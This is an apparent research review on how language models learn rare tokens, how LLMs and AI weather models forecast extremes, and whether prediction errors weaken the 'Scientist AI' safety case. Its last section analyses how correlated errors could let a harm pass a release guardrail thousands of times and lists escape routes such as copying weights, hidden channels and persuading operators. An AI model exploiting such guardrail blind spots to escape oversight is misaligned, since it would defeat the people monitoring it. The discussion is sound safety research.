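In both families, the larger model's loss was about 15% lower on common words but only 1% to 2% lower on rare ones. The rare words occur about once in every 100 million words of web text, so each appears thousands of times in a training set of hundreds of billions of tokens. A lack of examples is therefore not an obvious explanation for the small improvement on rare words.

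However, these figures include the entropy of the text, and a rare word is seldom predictable from the words before it. If most of the 4.99 nats is unavoidable, a fall of 0.06 nats could be a substantial part of the excess loss.

According to Chung and Kim, the 2,500 most common words accounted for about 48% of the total loss of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, compared with almost 70% for the 1B model. The overall losses were 4.32 and 2.51 nats, which implies that about four-fifths of the larger model's improvement came from words outside the top 2,500. The small model's loss is far out of line with the other models' losses, so something else may have gone wrong with it. Still, increasing model size may help a good deal with moderately rare words before the gains shift to common ones.

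A rare word should get a low probability, so loss alone can't show whether a model has learned to use it correctly. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, by checking whether the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. They generated 67,000 pairs at each of three levels of word frequency. Words at the rarest level occur between once in 6 million and once in 60 million words.

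Rare words made sentences much less probable, but they barely affected the choice between correct and incorrect ones. Accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points from the most common words to the rarest. Larger models were not consistently more robust:

| Family | Smaller model's loss of accuracy | Larger model's loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |
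| Qwen2.5 (7B, 72B) | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Gemma 4 (E4B, 31B) | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |

The drop was small on average but larger in some cases. Models handled agreement between words, such as "this book" and "these books", about as well with rare words as with common ones, because one rule covers every noun. They did worse with rare words when the answer depended on a fact about the particular word, such as that someone can be "lugged" but not "lolled", or that a bhikkhuni (a Buddhist nun) is a woman. This fits the expectation that limited models keep general rules and drop rare facts that no rule covers, though White and Arase did not test whether capacity was the cause.

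### Why more text helps so slowly

However much text a model has seen, some of what comes next will be new. The statistician I. J. Good estimated that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. LeBrun and colleagues applied this estimate to web text and found that, even after 10 million sequences of three or more words, the next one still had a substantial chance of being new.

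Cao and colleagues use the same quantity to explain why larger models are hardly better at keeping long passages coherent. Suppose the ith most common item in a language has probability proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1.

1. In a sample of m items, those seen about once have a probability near 1/m.
2. Their ranks are therefore near m^(1/α), and there are roughly that many of them.
3. Together they make up a share of the sample proportional to m^(1/α)/m, or m^(1/α − 1).

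Ten times as much data cuts the share of items seen only once by a factor of 2.2 when α = 1.5, but by a factor of only 1.2 when α = 1.1, because a larger sample keeps bringing in new rare items. In Cao and colleagues' simplified model, once a generator produces an item it saw only once in training, everything it produces afterward is confused. Incoherence should then decline as slowly as the share of items seen once.

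The experiments used models with 0.41 to 72 billion parameters, which continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers fitted the gap between the entropy of the models' own text and the models' loss on human text as a power of model size. α, estimated from word frequencies, was about 0.9 for Wikipedia, 1.1 for stories and 1.5 for code.

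| Text | Exponent predicted from word frequencies | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the gap tenfold would take ten billion times the scale. The agreement with the prediction is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets. Also, the theory concerns the amount of data, while the measurements compare models by size, and in most families the two could have changed together. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, so size alone seems to have barely helped on prose and helped modestly on code.

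Users seldom see the confused text because developers suppress it. They can lower the temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, or fine-tune the model to follow instructions. Cao and colleagues found that both methods reduce the entropy of generated text but raise the loss on human text. The methods take probability away from things people write as well as from nonsense. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

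Wang and colleagues sped up learning without adding more text by giving extra weight to passages containing tokens the model was about to learn. The loss on held-out text fell 11% faster, but that figure is an average, so the improvement could come mostly from common text.

### Giving rare tokens a better design

The vector that a language model stores for a rare token gets little useful training. *Leviathan* (Batley and Saha, 2026) replaces the vectors used to read tokens with a compact function. The function writes each token's position in the vocabulary as a three-digit number in base 59, looks up a vector for each digit, adds the three vectors and passes the sum through a smooth curve. Tokens that share a digit use some of the same parameters, so training on common tokens also improves the representation of rare ones. The model keeps a full set of vectors for predicting tokens, whereas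 the baseline uses one set for both reading and predicting.

The improvement over the baseline, in nats, was largest for the rarest tokens:

| Occurrences per 100 million training tokens | 400M model | 1.2B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| 10–99 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100–999 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.007 | 0.028 |

A gain of 1.65 nats means the larger model typically gave the rarest tokens about five times as much probability as the baseline did, but its overall loss was only 0.087 nats lower. The test text contained 2,325 tokens from the top row and 514,653 from the bottom row, so the bottom row's tiny gain contributed nearly four times as much to the average as the top row's gain.

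The baseline's higher loss was apparently not due to a shortage of parameters. At the 400M scale, Batley and Saha trained another model with ordinary, separate vectors for reading and predicting, which had 50% more parameters than the baseline. Its loss was 2.801 nats, compared with 2.784 for the baseline and 2.724 for Leviathan. But they broke down the results by frequency only for the baseline and Leviathan, so it isn't clear how much of the gain on rare tokens comes from sharing parameters and how much from separating reading and predicting. They ran each configuration only once, and the 1.2B model trained on nearly three times as much text as the 400M model, so its larger gain may not be due to size.

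The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, may also affect how much of a network's capacity goes to rare tokens. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) compared AdamW, a standard optimizer that sets each weight's step separately, with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole so that a few directions don't dominate the change. They varied the width of one type of layer from one to eight times the model's base width and kept the training data fixed at 3.15 billion tokens.

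For each width, they estimated how many independent directions the layer used. The estimate is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the layer's activity along direction i. It is 100 for a layer that uses 100 directions equally and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. On the rarer third of the text, the estimate grew as width to the power 0.44 under AdamW and 1.02 under Muon, so doubling the width gave about 1.4 times as many directions with AdamW and twice as many with Muon. A larger model showed a similar contrast, and training with AdamW for twice as long lowered its exponent to 0.18.

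This is only indirect evidence about errors, because Jha and Reagen measured the directions a layer uses, not its loss on rare tokens. Their rarest third also includes many fairly ordinary words, and Muon's advantage was even larger for tokens of medium frequency. Still, the result suggests that a network can have capacity for rare distinctions that it doesn't use, which would look like a capacity limit to anyone who compared only model sizes.

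### When low loss still misses good answers

People often let a language model try a hard problem many times and keep the best answer. This works only if the model gives good answers enough probability to produce one within the number of attempts allowed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the share of responses that the model underestimates by a factor of N or more:

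Cov_N = P(p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N), with y drawn from the true distribution p.

The logarithm of this ratio is LeBrun and colleagues' error with the sign reversed. KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over all responses, while Cov_N measures how often the logarithm is large, so a low Cov_N is good.

A small KL divergence limits Cov_N, but the limit is loose:

Cov_N ≤ KL(p||q)/(ln N − 1).

This divergence is for a whole response, so it adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens. At N = 1,000, the model could then underestimate the probability of up to 17% of responses by a factor of 1,000 or more. Over 1,000 tokens, the excess comes to 10 nats, and the formula gives no guarantee. In an experiment with reasoning problems on graphs, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence kept falling during training while coverage got worse. The checkpoint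 with the lowest divergence was not the best one when the model could make many attempts.

Their main theorem, however, shows that when the model family contains the true distribution, fitting by cross-entropy achieves good coverage with less data than it needs to achieve low divergence. To see why, suppose an event has a small probability d and none of the n training examples contains it. The best fit to those examples assigns the event zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite. But Cov_N is only d, which is probably no more than a few times 1/n because the event didn't appear in n examples.

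So a model can have excellent coverage and still treat a rare accident as impossible. This is a serious problem for someone who needs the probability of the accident, though it hardly matters to someone looking for one good answer among many. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker for capacity-limited models, because their coverage error can depend on the smallest divergence the model family allows.

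The optimizer also affects coverage error. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of models, coverage error can grow with response length under plain gradient descent. Rescaling each update by its size removes this dependence.

### Size, data or design?

Chung and Kim also varied the vocabulary size, and combining those runs gives a rough comparison of size, data and design. A model with a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens splits most rare words into pieces, while with 196,000 tokens many more of them have their own token. The table gives the loss in nats, where "rare words" are the 20,000 rarest in the text.

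| Model and training text | All words, 24K | Rare words, 24K | All words, 196K | Rare words, 196K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85M parameters, 10 billion tokens | 3.18 | 11.2 | 3.14 | 13.4 |
| 85M parameters, 30 billion tokens | 2.99 | 10.2 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| 450M parameters, 10 billion tokens | 2.99 | 9.7 | 2.89 | 12.8 |

In every row, the larger vocabulary lowers the overall loss and raises the loss on rare words. A developer who chose the vocabulary by overall loss would pick the larger one, even though it does worse on rare words.

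Enlarging the model helped rare words more than adding data did when the vocabulary was small, but less when it was large. This may be because pieces of words are common, so a model sees many examples of each and mainly needs the capacity to combine them, while a token for a single rare word has few examples. The comparison is rough because the rarest words in the larger body of text may differ from those in the smaller one.

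This also helps reconcile Chung and Kim's results on Pythia with the threshold experiments, in which larger models learned rarer facts. Increasing a model's size helps when the text already contains enough examples but the model lacks the capacity to learn from them. More data helps with items that the model has seen only a few times, but in heavy-tailed text new rare items keep appearing, so that part of the error shrinks slowly. An architecture that applies what it learns from common tokens to rare ones can reduce the error without a much larger model or much more data. The evidence on optimizers covers how networks use their capacity and how simple models learn, but does not yet show that a different optimizer lowers a large model's loss on rare text.

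## Do trained models misjudge tail risks in practice?

A model can give rare sentences too little probability without misjudging any danger, because most rare sentences are harmless. Researchers therefore have to test how well models judge tail risks by comparing forecasts of events with what happened. Models err in both directions. Language models sometimes greatly exaggerate how far an epidemic could spread or a price could rise, while weather models have often understated record heat and the strongest storms.

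### Growth that suddenly stops

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested how 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, forecast quantities whose growth speeds up and may then stop. Each model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each future value. If the 90th percentiles are right, nine outcomes in ten should fall below them.

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule that adds up the Brier score over every threshold. For a measles forecast, it scores the stated chance of more than 100 cases, more than 101 cases, and so on. The table shows the rank correlation between forecast quality and a general capability index. The correlation is positive if more capable models forecast better and negative if they forecast worse.

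| Quantity to forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Money, territory and so on in a strategy game, furthest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
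| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

At short range, more capable models did better even in the strategy game (+0.67) and on measles (+0.64). They also did better when growth was steady before a crash, so a crash alone did not cause the reversal. The reversal came from the 90th percentile, which more capable models raised by projecting accelerating growth further, while their 10th percentile barely changed. In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

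The models overstated the size of extreme outcomes, contrary to the simple expectation that models understate tails, but they did not overstate how often high outcomes occur. On average, only 61% of outcomes in the strategy game fell below the models' 90th percentiles, and only 21% did for measles 16 weeks ahead. By that measure the upper tail was too low. More capable models came closer to the correct 90% but scored worse, because CRPS depends on how far the outcome is from the forecast. In the part of the score that applies to the 90th percentile, the penalty is 900 for an outcome 1,000 cases above the forecast and 100,000 for an outcome a million cases below it, so one enormous overestimate can outweigh a hundred ordinary underestimates.

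Some of the high forecasts may have been reasonable given the information the models had. Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had stopped in them, and similar series that kept growing might have justified a high upper tail. They did not select the measles seasons or the games in this way. But the models were given most of the real-world series as numbers without context, so their forecasts may have reflected other kinds of accelerating growth as well as epidemics. Telling them that the measles numbers described a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date made the Covid-19 correlation positive. Naming the hyperinflations did not help, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions.

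The evidence is also stronger for the simulated epidemics, where the 95% interval runs from −0.83 to −0.26, than for the strategy game and measles, where the intervals only just exclude zero. Leaving out three similar models from Mistral halves the measles correlation.

### What a single threshold hides

Merrill and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.45 under the Brier score. To check whether the question type explained the difference, they used each model's five percentiles to calculate its implied chance of exceeding the median outcome. The correlation was +0.50 when they scored those forecasts with the Brier score and −0.51 when they scored the same forecasts with CRPS.

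The Brier score for a threshold of 1,500 cases depends only on how much probability the model puts above 1,500, so moving 10% of the probability from 2,000 cases to a billion doesn't change the score. Using several thresholds did not reveal the problem either. On measles, Merrill and colleagues tried nine, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. CRPS also counts thresholds far above any actual outcome, which is probably where the extra loss came from.

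They recommend testing forecasters with CRPS, the log score, or the Brier score at many thresholds in the upper tail. The log score, however, would miss much of this error. Suppose the outcome is 1,000 cases, and a forecast puts 90% of its probability close to 1,000 and 10% on a billion. The distant 10% adds about 10 million to the CRPS. It adds only 0.11 nats to the log score, and would add the same amount if it were on 2,000 cases instead. Cross-entropy training therefore penalizes a model for misplacing the 10%, but the penalty doesn't depend on how far away the misplaced probability is.

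### Why we know little about unlikely yes-or-no events

Most tests of language-model forecasters use yes-or-no questions and report an average score. Few seem to report separate results for low-probability questions, so the direction and size of the models' errors on those questions remain largely unknown.

An average Brier score is a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some skill on the coin flips gets a better score of about 0.10. For events with a 0.1% chance, even perfect foresight would improve the Brier score by only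 0.001.

Scoring the unlikely questions separately would introduce other problems. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for automated systems that decide how questions turned out. At 1%, an event with a true probability of 0.1% would appear to happen 1.1% of the time, so a perfect forecaster would seem to underestimate it elevenfold. Questions written from news reports have a similar bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened.

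Forecasting benchmarks also have too few questions to test tail risks well. ForecastBench, a leading benchmark, had 6,402 questions in the version that Paleka and colleagues examined, and half of them came from one database of armed conflicts. If every question had a true probability of 0.1%, only about six events would happen. A single shock, such as a pandemic, could also affect many answers at once.

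Testing models on past events would provide more questions, but the answers may already be in the models' training data or be hinted at in search results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the search to pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute still featured prominently, because the search engine ranked old pages using later knowledge. Disasters are especially hard to use in such tests because people write so much about them afterward.

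Merrill and colleagues' study avoids some of these problems. The outcomes of its newly generated games and simulated epidemics could not have been in the models' training data. Some of the historical data might have been, but that should have helped the more capable models, which did worse. The 60 countries and 19 cities provide less independent evidence than their numbers suggest, because the countries shared one pandemic and the cities shared one housing bubble. The 35 measles seasons are a better sample.

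### Separating prediction from later training

These errors may not come from cross-entropy alone, because the main comparison used chat models. After cross-entropy training, developers train these models further, partly by reinforcement learning, which can shift their probabilities away from those they learned by prediction. Chat models also write their percentiles as text, and even a perfect predictor of text would write the forecasts that people tend to write, which can be wrong.

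Merrill and colleagues therefore compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 at two sizes. The base versions had been trained only to predict text. They gave each model the start of a simulated epidemic as a list of numbers, had it continue the list ten times, and calculated the CRPS from the ten continuations. The table shows the error 210 days ahead over 100 epidemics. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of the errors.

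| Model | Median error | Trimmed mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70B, chat | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405B, base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405B, chat | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

No simulated population had more than a million people, so the chat models' largest forecasts were impossibly high. The later training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. But the larger base model's trimmed mean error was 22 times the smaller one's. Training on prediction alone can therefore produce this problem, and later training can make it much worse. A lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, since the larger model did worse. When growth was steady, all four models had similar errors.

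This is the most direct evidence about forecasts from language models trained only by prediction, but it comes from one family of models. The chat versions differ from the base versions in several kinds of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Merrill and colleagues also generated the continuations at a reduced temperature and excluded the least likely tokens, which changes the tails of the distribution they were measuring.

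Other models trained only to predict have made the opposite error. LeBrun and colleagues trained models on an artificial language, and the models gave its rarest sentences too little probability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested general-purpose models for forecasting numerical series. Overconfident models were usually even more overconfident at the 10th and 90th percentiles, while well-calibrated models had only small errors there. Those percentiles are much less extreme than the one-in-a-thousand events that matter most for safety.

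### Record-breaking weather

Weather models are a cleaner comparison because they are trained only to predict, their training losses are public, and the weather they forecast is later measured. None of the models discussed here was trained with cross-entropy, but several were trained with CRPS, so their results can show whether training on a proper score for the whole forecast distribution helps.

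*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, a leading physics-based forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF. The AI models did better than HRES on most ordinary measures but worse on temperatures and winds that broke local records. They predicted too few records and underestimated how intense the records were, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The three models also tended to err on the same events.

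These models give one number for each place and time. GraphCast's training minimizes squared error, for which the best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 44°C and a 90% chance of 34°C, that average is 35°C, so the forecast doesn't show the risk of a heatwave. Pangu-Weather and Fuxi minimize absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median, here 34°C.

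Looking only at days when records fell makes the problem seem worse. Suppose the temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the forecast is always the correct mean. The forecast is then too low by an average of 3.1°C on days above 40°C, 4.7°C on days above 42°C and 6.6°C on days above 44°C. Even a perfect forecast of the mean therefore produces the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. HRES is a single simulation of the weather, so averaging does not smooth its peaks.

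Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and also compared the models on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the 2020 comparison and found that the ranking for temperature depends on which data count as the truth. On temperature records, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used to train them, while HRES had smaller errors against its own starting conditions. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both.

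Newer AI weather models produce many possible forecasts, called an ensemble, so they can express a small chance of an extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. WeatherNext 2 was trained to minimize CRPS. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, is a diffusion model, trained to turn random noise into samples of possible weather. Three days ahead, the AI models predicted record heat in total about 3% to 6% more often than it occurred, while the physics-based ensemble predicted it about a third less often than it occurred. WeatherNext 2 showed little sign of the overconfidence that Buchweitz and colleagues had suggested training on CRPS favors.

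Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. The gap was smaller at individual weather stations, where 62% to 63% of the records were hotter than every physics-based forecast and about half were hotter than every AI forecast.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also examined more extreme temperatures, which beat the old record by more than two standard deviations of that place's monthly maximum. All four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based one when forecasting two days ahead. WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen predicted about two-thirds as many of these extremes as occurred, while U-Cast and a small version of GenCast predicted more than twice as many. The physics-based ensemble predicted eight times as many. There were only 28 such cases, some probably from the same heatwave, so these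 ratios are very uncertain.

A model can also get a better tail score without giving better warnings. When Van Velthoven and colleagues counted every broken heat record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over the physics-based ensemble came from cases where no record was broken. It gave fewer false alarms but was hardly better when records were broken. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* makes the related point that forecasts can pass standard calibration checks and still be unreliable for extremes.

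### Storms stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from a weather model's training data to see whether it could still predict them. They used FourCastNet, which gives a single forecast and is trained to minimize a form of squared error. They trained one version on all the data and a second without the periods that contained tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5. For a third, they removed the same amount of data but kept all the strong storms.

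The researchers tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms. The two versions trained on strong storms predicted how the storms would develop fairly well, though they understated the storms' strength. The version trained without strong storms predicted much weaker storms. It forecast that Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, would reach only about Category 3. Yet its scores for global weather were about the same as the other versions', so an average score would not have revealed the false negatives. All the versions used the same network, so missing data caused this failure, not a lack of capacity.

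FourCastNet did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from its training data. It predicted Category 5 storms there with some skill, apparently by generalizing from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were just as low, because they develop through different physical processes.

Weather models trained on whole distributions still understate strong winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both understated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

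| Model | Training objective | Result on extremes |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Squared error | Understated records |
| Pangu-Weather, Fuxi | Absolute error | Understated records |
| FourCastNet | A form of squared error | Understated Category 5 storms |
| GenCast, WeatherGen | Diffusion | Nearly calibrated on record heat, understated cyclone winds |
| FGN, WeatherNext 2 | CRPS | Nearly calibrated on record heat, understated cyclone winds |
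| U-Cast | Absolute error, then CRPS | Beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Squared error, then flow matching (similar to diffusion) | Beat the physics-based ensemble on heat, cold and wind records |
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS | Smaller cyclone wind bias than GenCast for about six days |

Models trained to predict whole distributions therefore seem to handle record temperatures better than models trained on squared error. But no experiment here trained the same network both ways, and the models also differ in data and design. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite work by Biegert and colleagues (2026), who found that single-number AI forecasts often contain more information about extremes than HRES forecasts do, once both are statistically recalibrated. Squared-error training may therefore leave a model with useful information about the tail that its single-number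 forecast cannot represent.

The weak cyclone winds may come from the data instead. FGN and GenCast first trained on ERA5, which understates the strongest cyclone winds, and their predicted winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on more detailed data. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this similarity does not prove that ERA5 is the cause. But a proper score computed against ERA5 would favor a model that reproduced its distribution perfectly, including the understated winds.

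## Are the errors unstructured enough for the safety case for honest predictors?

The weather models in the last section had no goals, but several understated the same records. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI trained only to predict is very unlikely to be dangerous, because a dangerous one would have to make many errors that fit together. This argument is strong for harms that require many different errors, but much weaker when all the errors can come from failing to make a single distinction. Capacity-limited models tend to fail in this second way.

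### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The paper describes a design called Scientist AI, which Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing. The core of the design is the Predictor, Q, which takes a statement such as "it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030" and gives the probability that it is true.

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed dataset of n records. Before training, software marks each record as either an established fact (a measurement, a proof or the output of a program) or a statement by a particular person or source. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would enter the data only as a statement by the Flat Earth Society. The Predictor then has to explain why people say what they say, which is meant to keep it from imitating them.

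The theorem requires a training loss that is zero for Pₙ and positive for any other Predictor, such as forward KL from Pₙ to Q averaged over all questions. It also measures harm using the posterior's probabilities instead of the true ones, so a Predictor that overlooks a hazard counts as accurate if the data contain no trace of that hazard. The theorem therefore covers capacity errors, which are differences between Q and Pₙ, but not errors caused by missing data, such as the missing storms in the cyclone experiment.

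Training must also ignore the consequences of the Predictor's answers. Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of it by what happens, or what they expect to happen, after they release an answer. Formally, training must treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a relabeling of the future that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss.

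In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecast influences the direction. Suppose a relabeling that swaps up and down leaves the Predictor unchanged. Then if it pushes the number up at +3, it must push the number down equally hard at −3. This Predictor can't steer the number toward 5 from every starting point, but it could still steer it toward zero.

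This is a good argument against aimed errors, and experience so far supports it. The forum essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that training on a purely predictive loss should produce a predictor, not an agent, and that this has held through substantial scaling. The essay puts the chance that such training creates a coherent misaligned model at 1–5%, down from an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

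A Predictor that ignores consequences can still make shared errors. Bengio and colleagues note that a Predictor satisfies the symmetry perfectly if it gives every statement the same probability. Such a Predictor is also the most extreme case of pooling.

### What the guardrail compares

Ordinary software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some designated harm H would be if it released the answer, and how likely H would be if it withheld it. The added risk is

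Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), or zero if this is negative,

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor's answer is 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold releases nothing. The same check can apply to the actions of another AI, a use that Bengio and colleagues already proposed in 2025.

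A Predictor counts as dangerous if the answers it releases with the guardrail in place together raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with releasing nothing. Small increases can accumulate over the deployment because α covers only one answer at a time. If each of 10,000 answers added 0.001 to the log-odds and the increases added up, the odds of harm would rise about 22,000-fold. The paper therefore assumes separately that the exact posterior, used with the same guardrail, would stay within A_safe.

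### The bound and its proof

The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band.

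At every training step, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof is short.

1. The Predictor at step t falls in exactly one band. The probability that it is dangerous is therefore the sum, over all bands, of the probability of being in the band times the dangerous fraction there.
2. By the definition of C_bad, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times what it was before training.
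3. By the definition of R_shell, the fraction before training was at most R_shell. Every band's dangerous fraction is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell.
4. The probabilities of the bands add up to one, so the same limit applies to the whole sum.

If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. Nobody can compute either quantity in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so the safety case depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

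R_shell should be small because a Predictor can reach a given loss in a huge number of ways, and few of them arrange the errors so that a harmful plan keeps passing the guardrail. C_bad should be small because training receives no signal about consequences. Training could favor dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something that affects training, such as the size of the gradients.

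### Ten thousand errors or one?

The paper illustrates the first point with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose severe harm to 100 users requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 replies in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that would make all of them is

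0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues call this a heuristic and state that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that show the whole pattern. Correlated errors therefore don't invalidate the proof, but they could make the tiny estimate of R_shell wrong.

Suppose the Predictor cannot distinguish a user who is slowly becoming dependent on the chatbot from one who is having a bad week. It will treat their conversations alike, and it may misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors cannot make this distinction, about 1% will misjudge all 10,000 replies.

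The next table shows some illustrative cases in between. It assumes that an error occurs when a normally distributed score falls in the lowest 1% of its distribution, and that every pair of scores has the same correlation.

| Correlation between scores | Chance of all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^−20,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.99 | about 0.3% |
| 1 | 1% |

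Even a moderate correlation between errors removes nearly all of the 20,000 zeros from the probability, although one in a trillion would still be very reassuring. The probability depends on how many independent causes the errors have. Ten unrelated distinctions that the model fails to make, with a probability of 1% each, would give 10⁻²⁰, however many replies each of them affected.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) uses Go to make the argument. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. The right move in Go depends on the position, so the player needs 100 different right choices. However, a hazard that keeps taking the same form can pass a guardrail 10,000 times because of a single error.

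The argument therefore works better for some harms than for others. To help an AI escape human oversight, a Predictor might have to misjudge a copy of the AI's weights, a hidden communication channel and an attempt to persuade an operator. These errors probably involve several distinctions, whereas the chatbot harm, the paper's example, comes mostly from repeating the same misjudgment.

The 1% figure may also be wrong for a shared error. Models of the same size trained on the same data are likely to drop many of the same distinctions, just as language models with different random seeds learned a given token at about the same point in training. Suppose that 1% of the random Predictors at some level of loss lack a distinction, but nearly all the trained ones lack it. C_bad must then be about 100, which makes the bound about 1, so the theorem is still true but guarantees nothing. Training can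 produce this result without any information about consequences, because it drops the distinction for being rare.

### Flat directions of the loss

An appendix to the paper gives a formula for an idealized case of its sparsity assumption, in which a Predictor's errors on d questions form a vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. If m of the questions matter for the harm, their average share of the total squared error is m/d, and a much larger share is extremely unlikely. For example, if 10,000 of a million questions matter, their average share is 1%, and by the formula the chance of a share of at least 2% is less than 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

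Now suppose the Predictor can't distinguish between questions within groups of 10,000, so each group shares one error, and the questions that matter form one of these groups. There are then only 100 independent errors. The average share is still 1%, but the critical group's share has about a 16% chance of reaching 2%, and in half of those cases the Predictor understates the risk.

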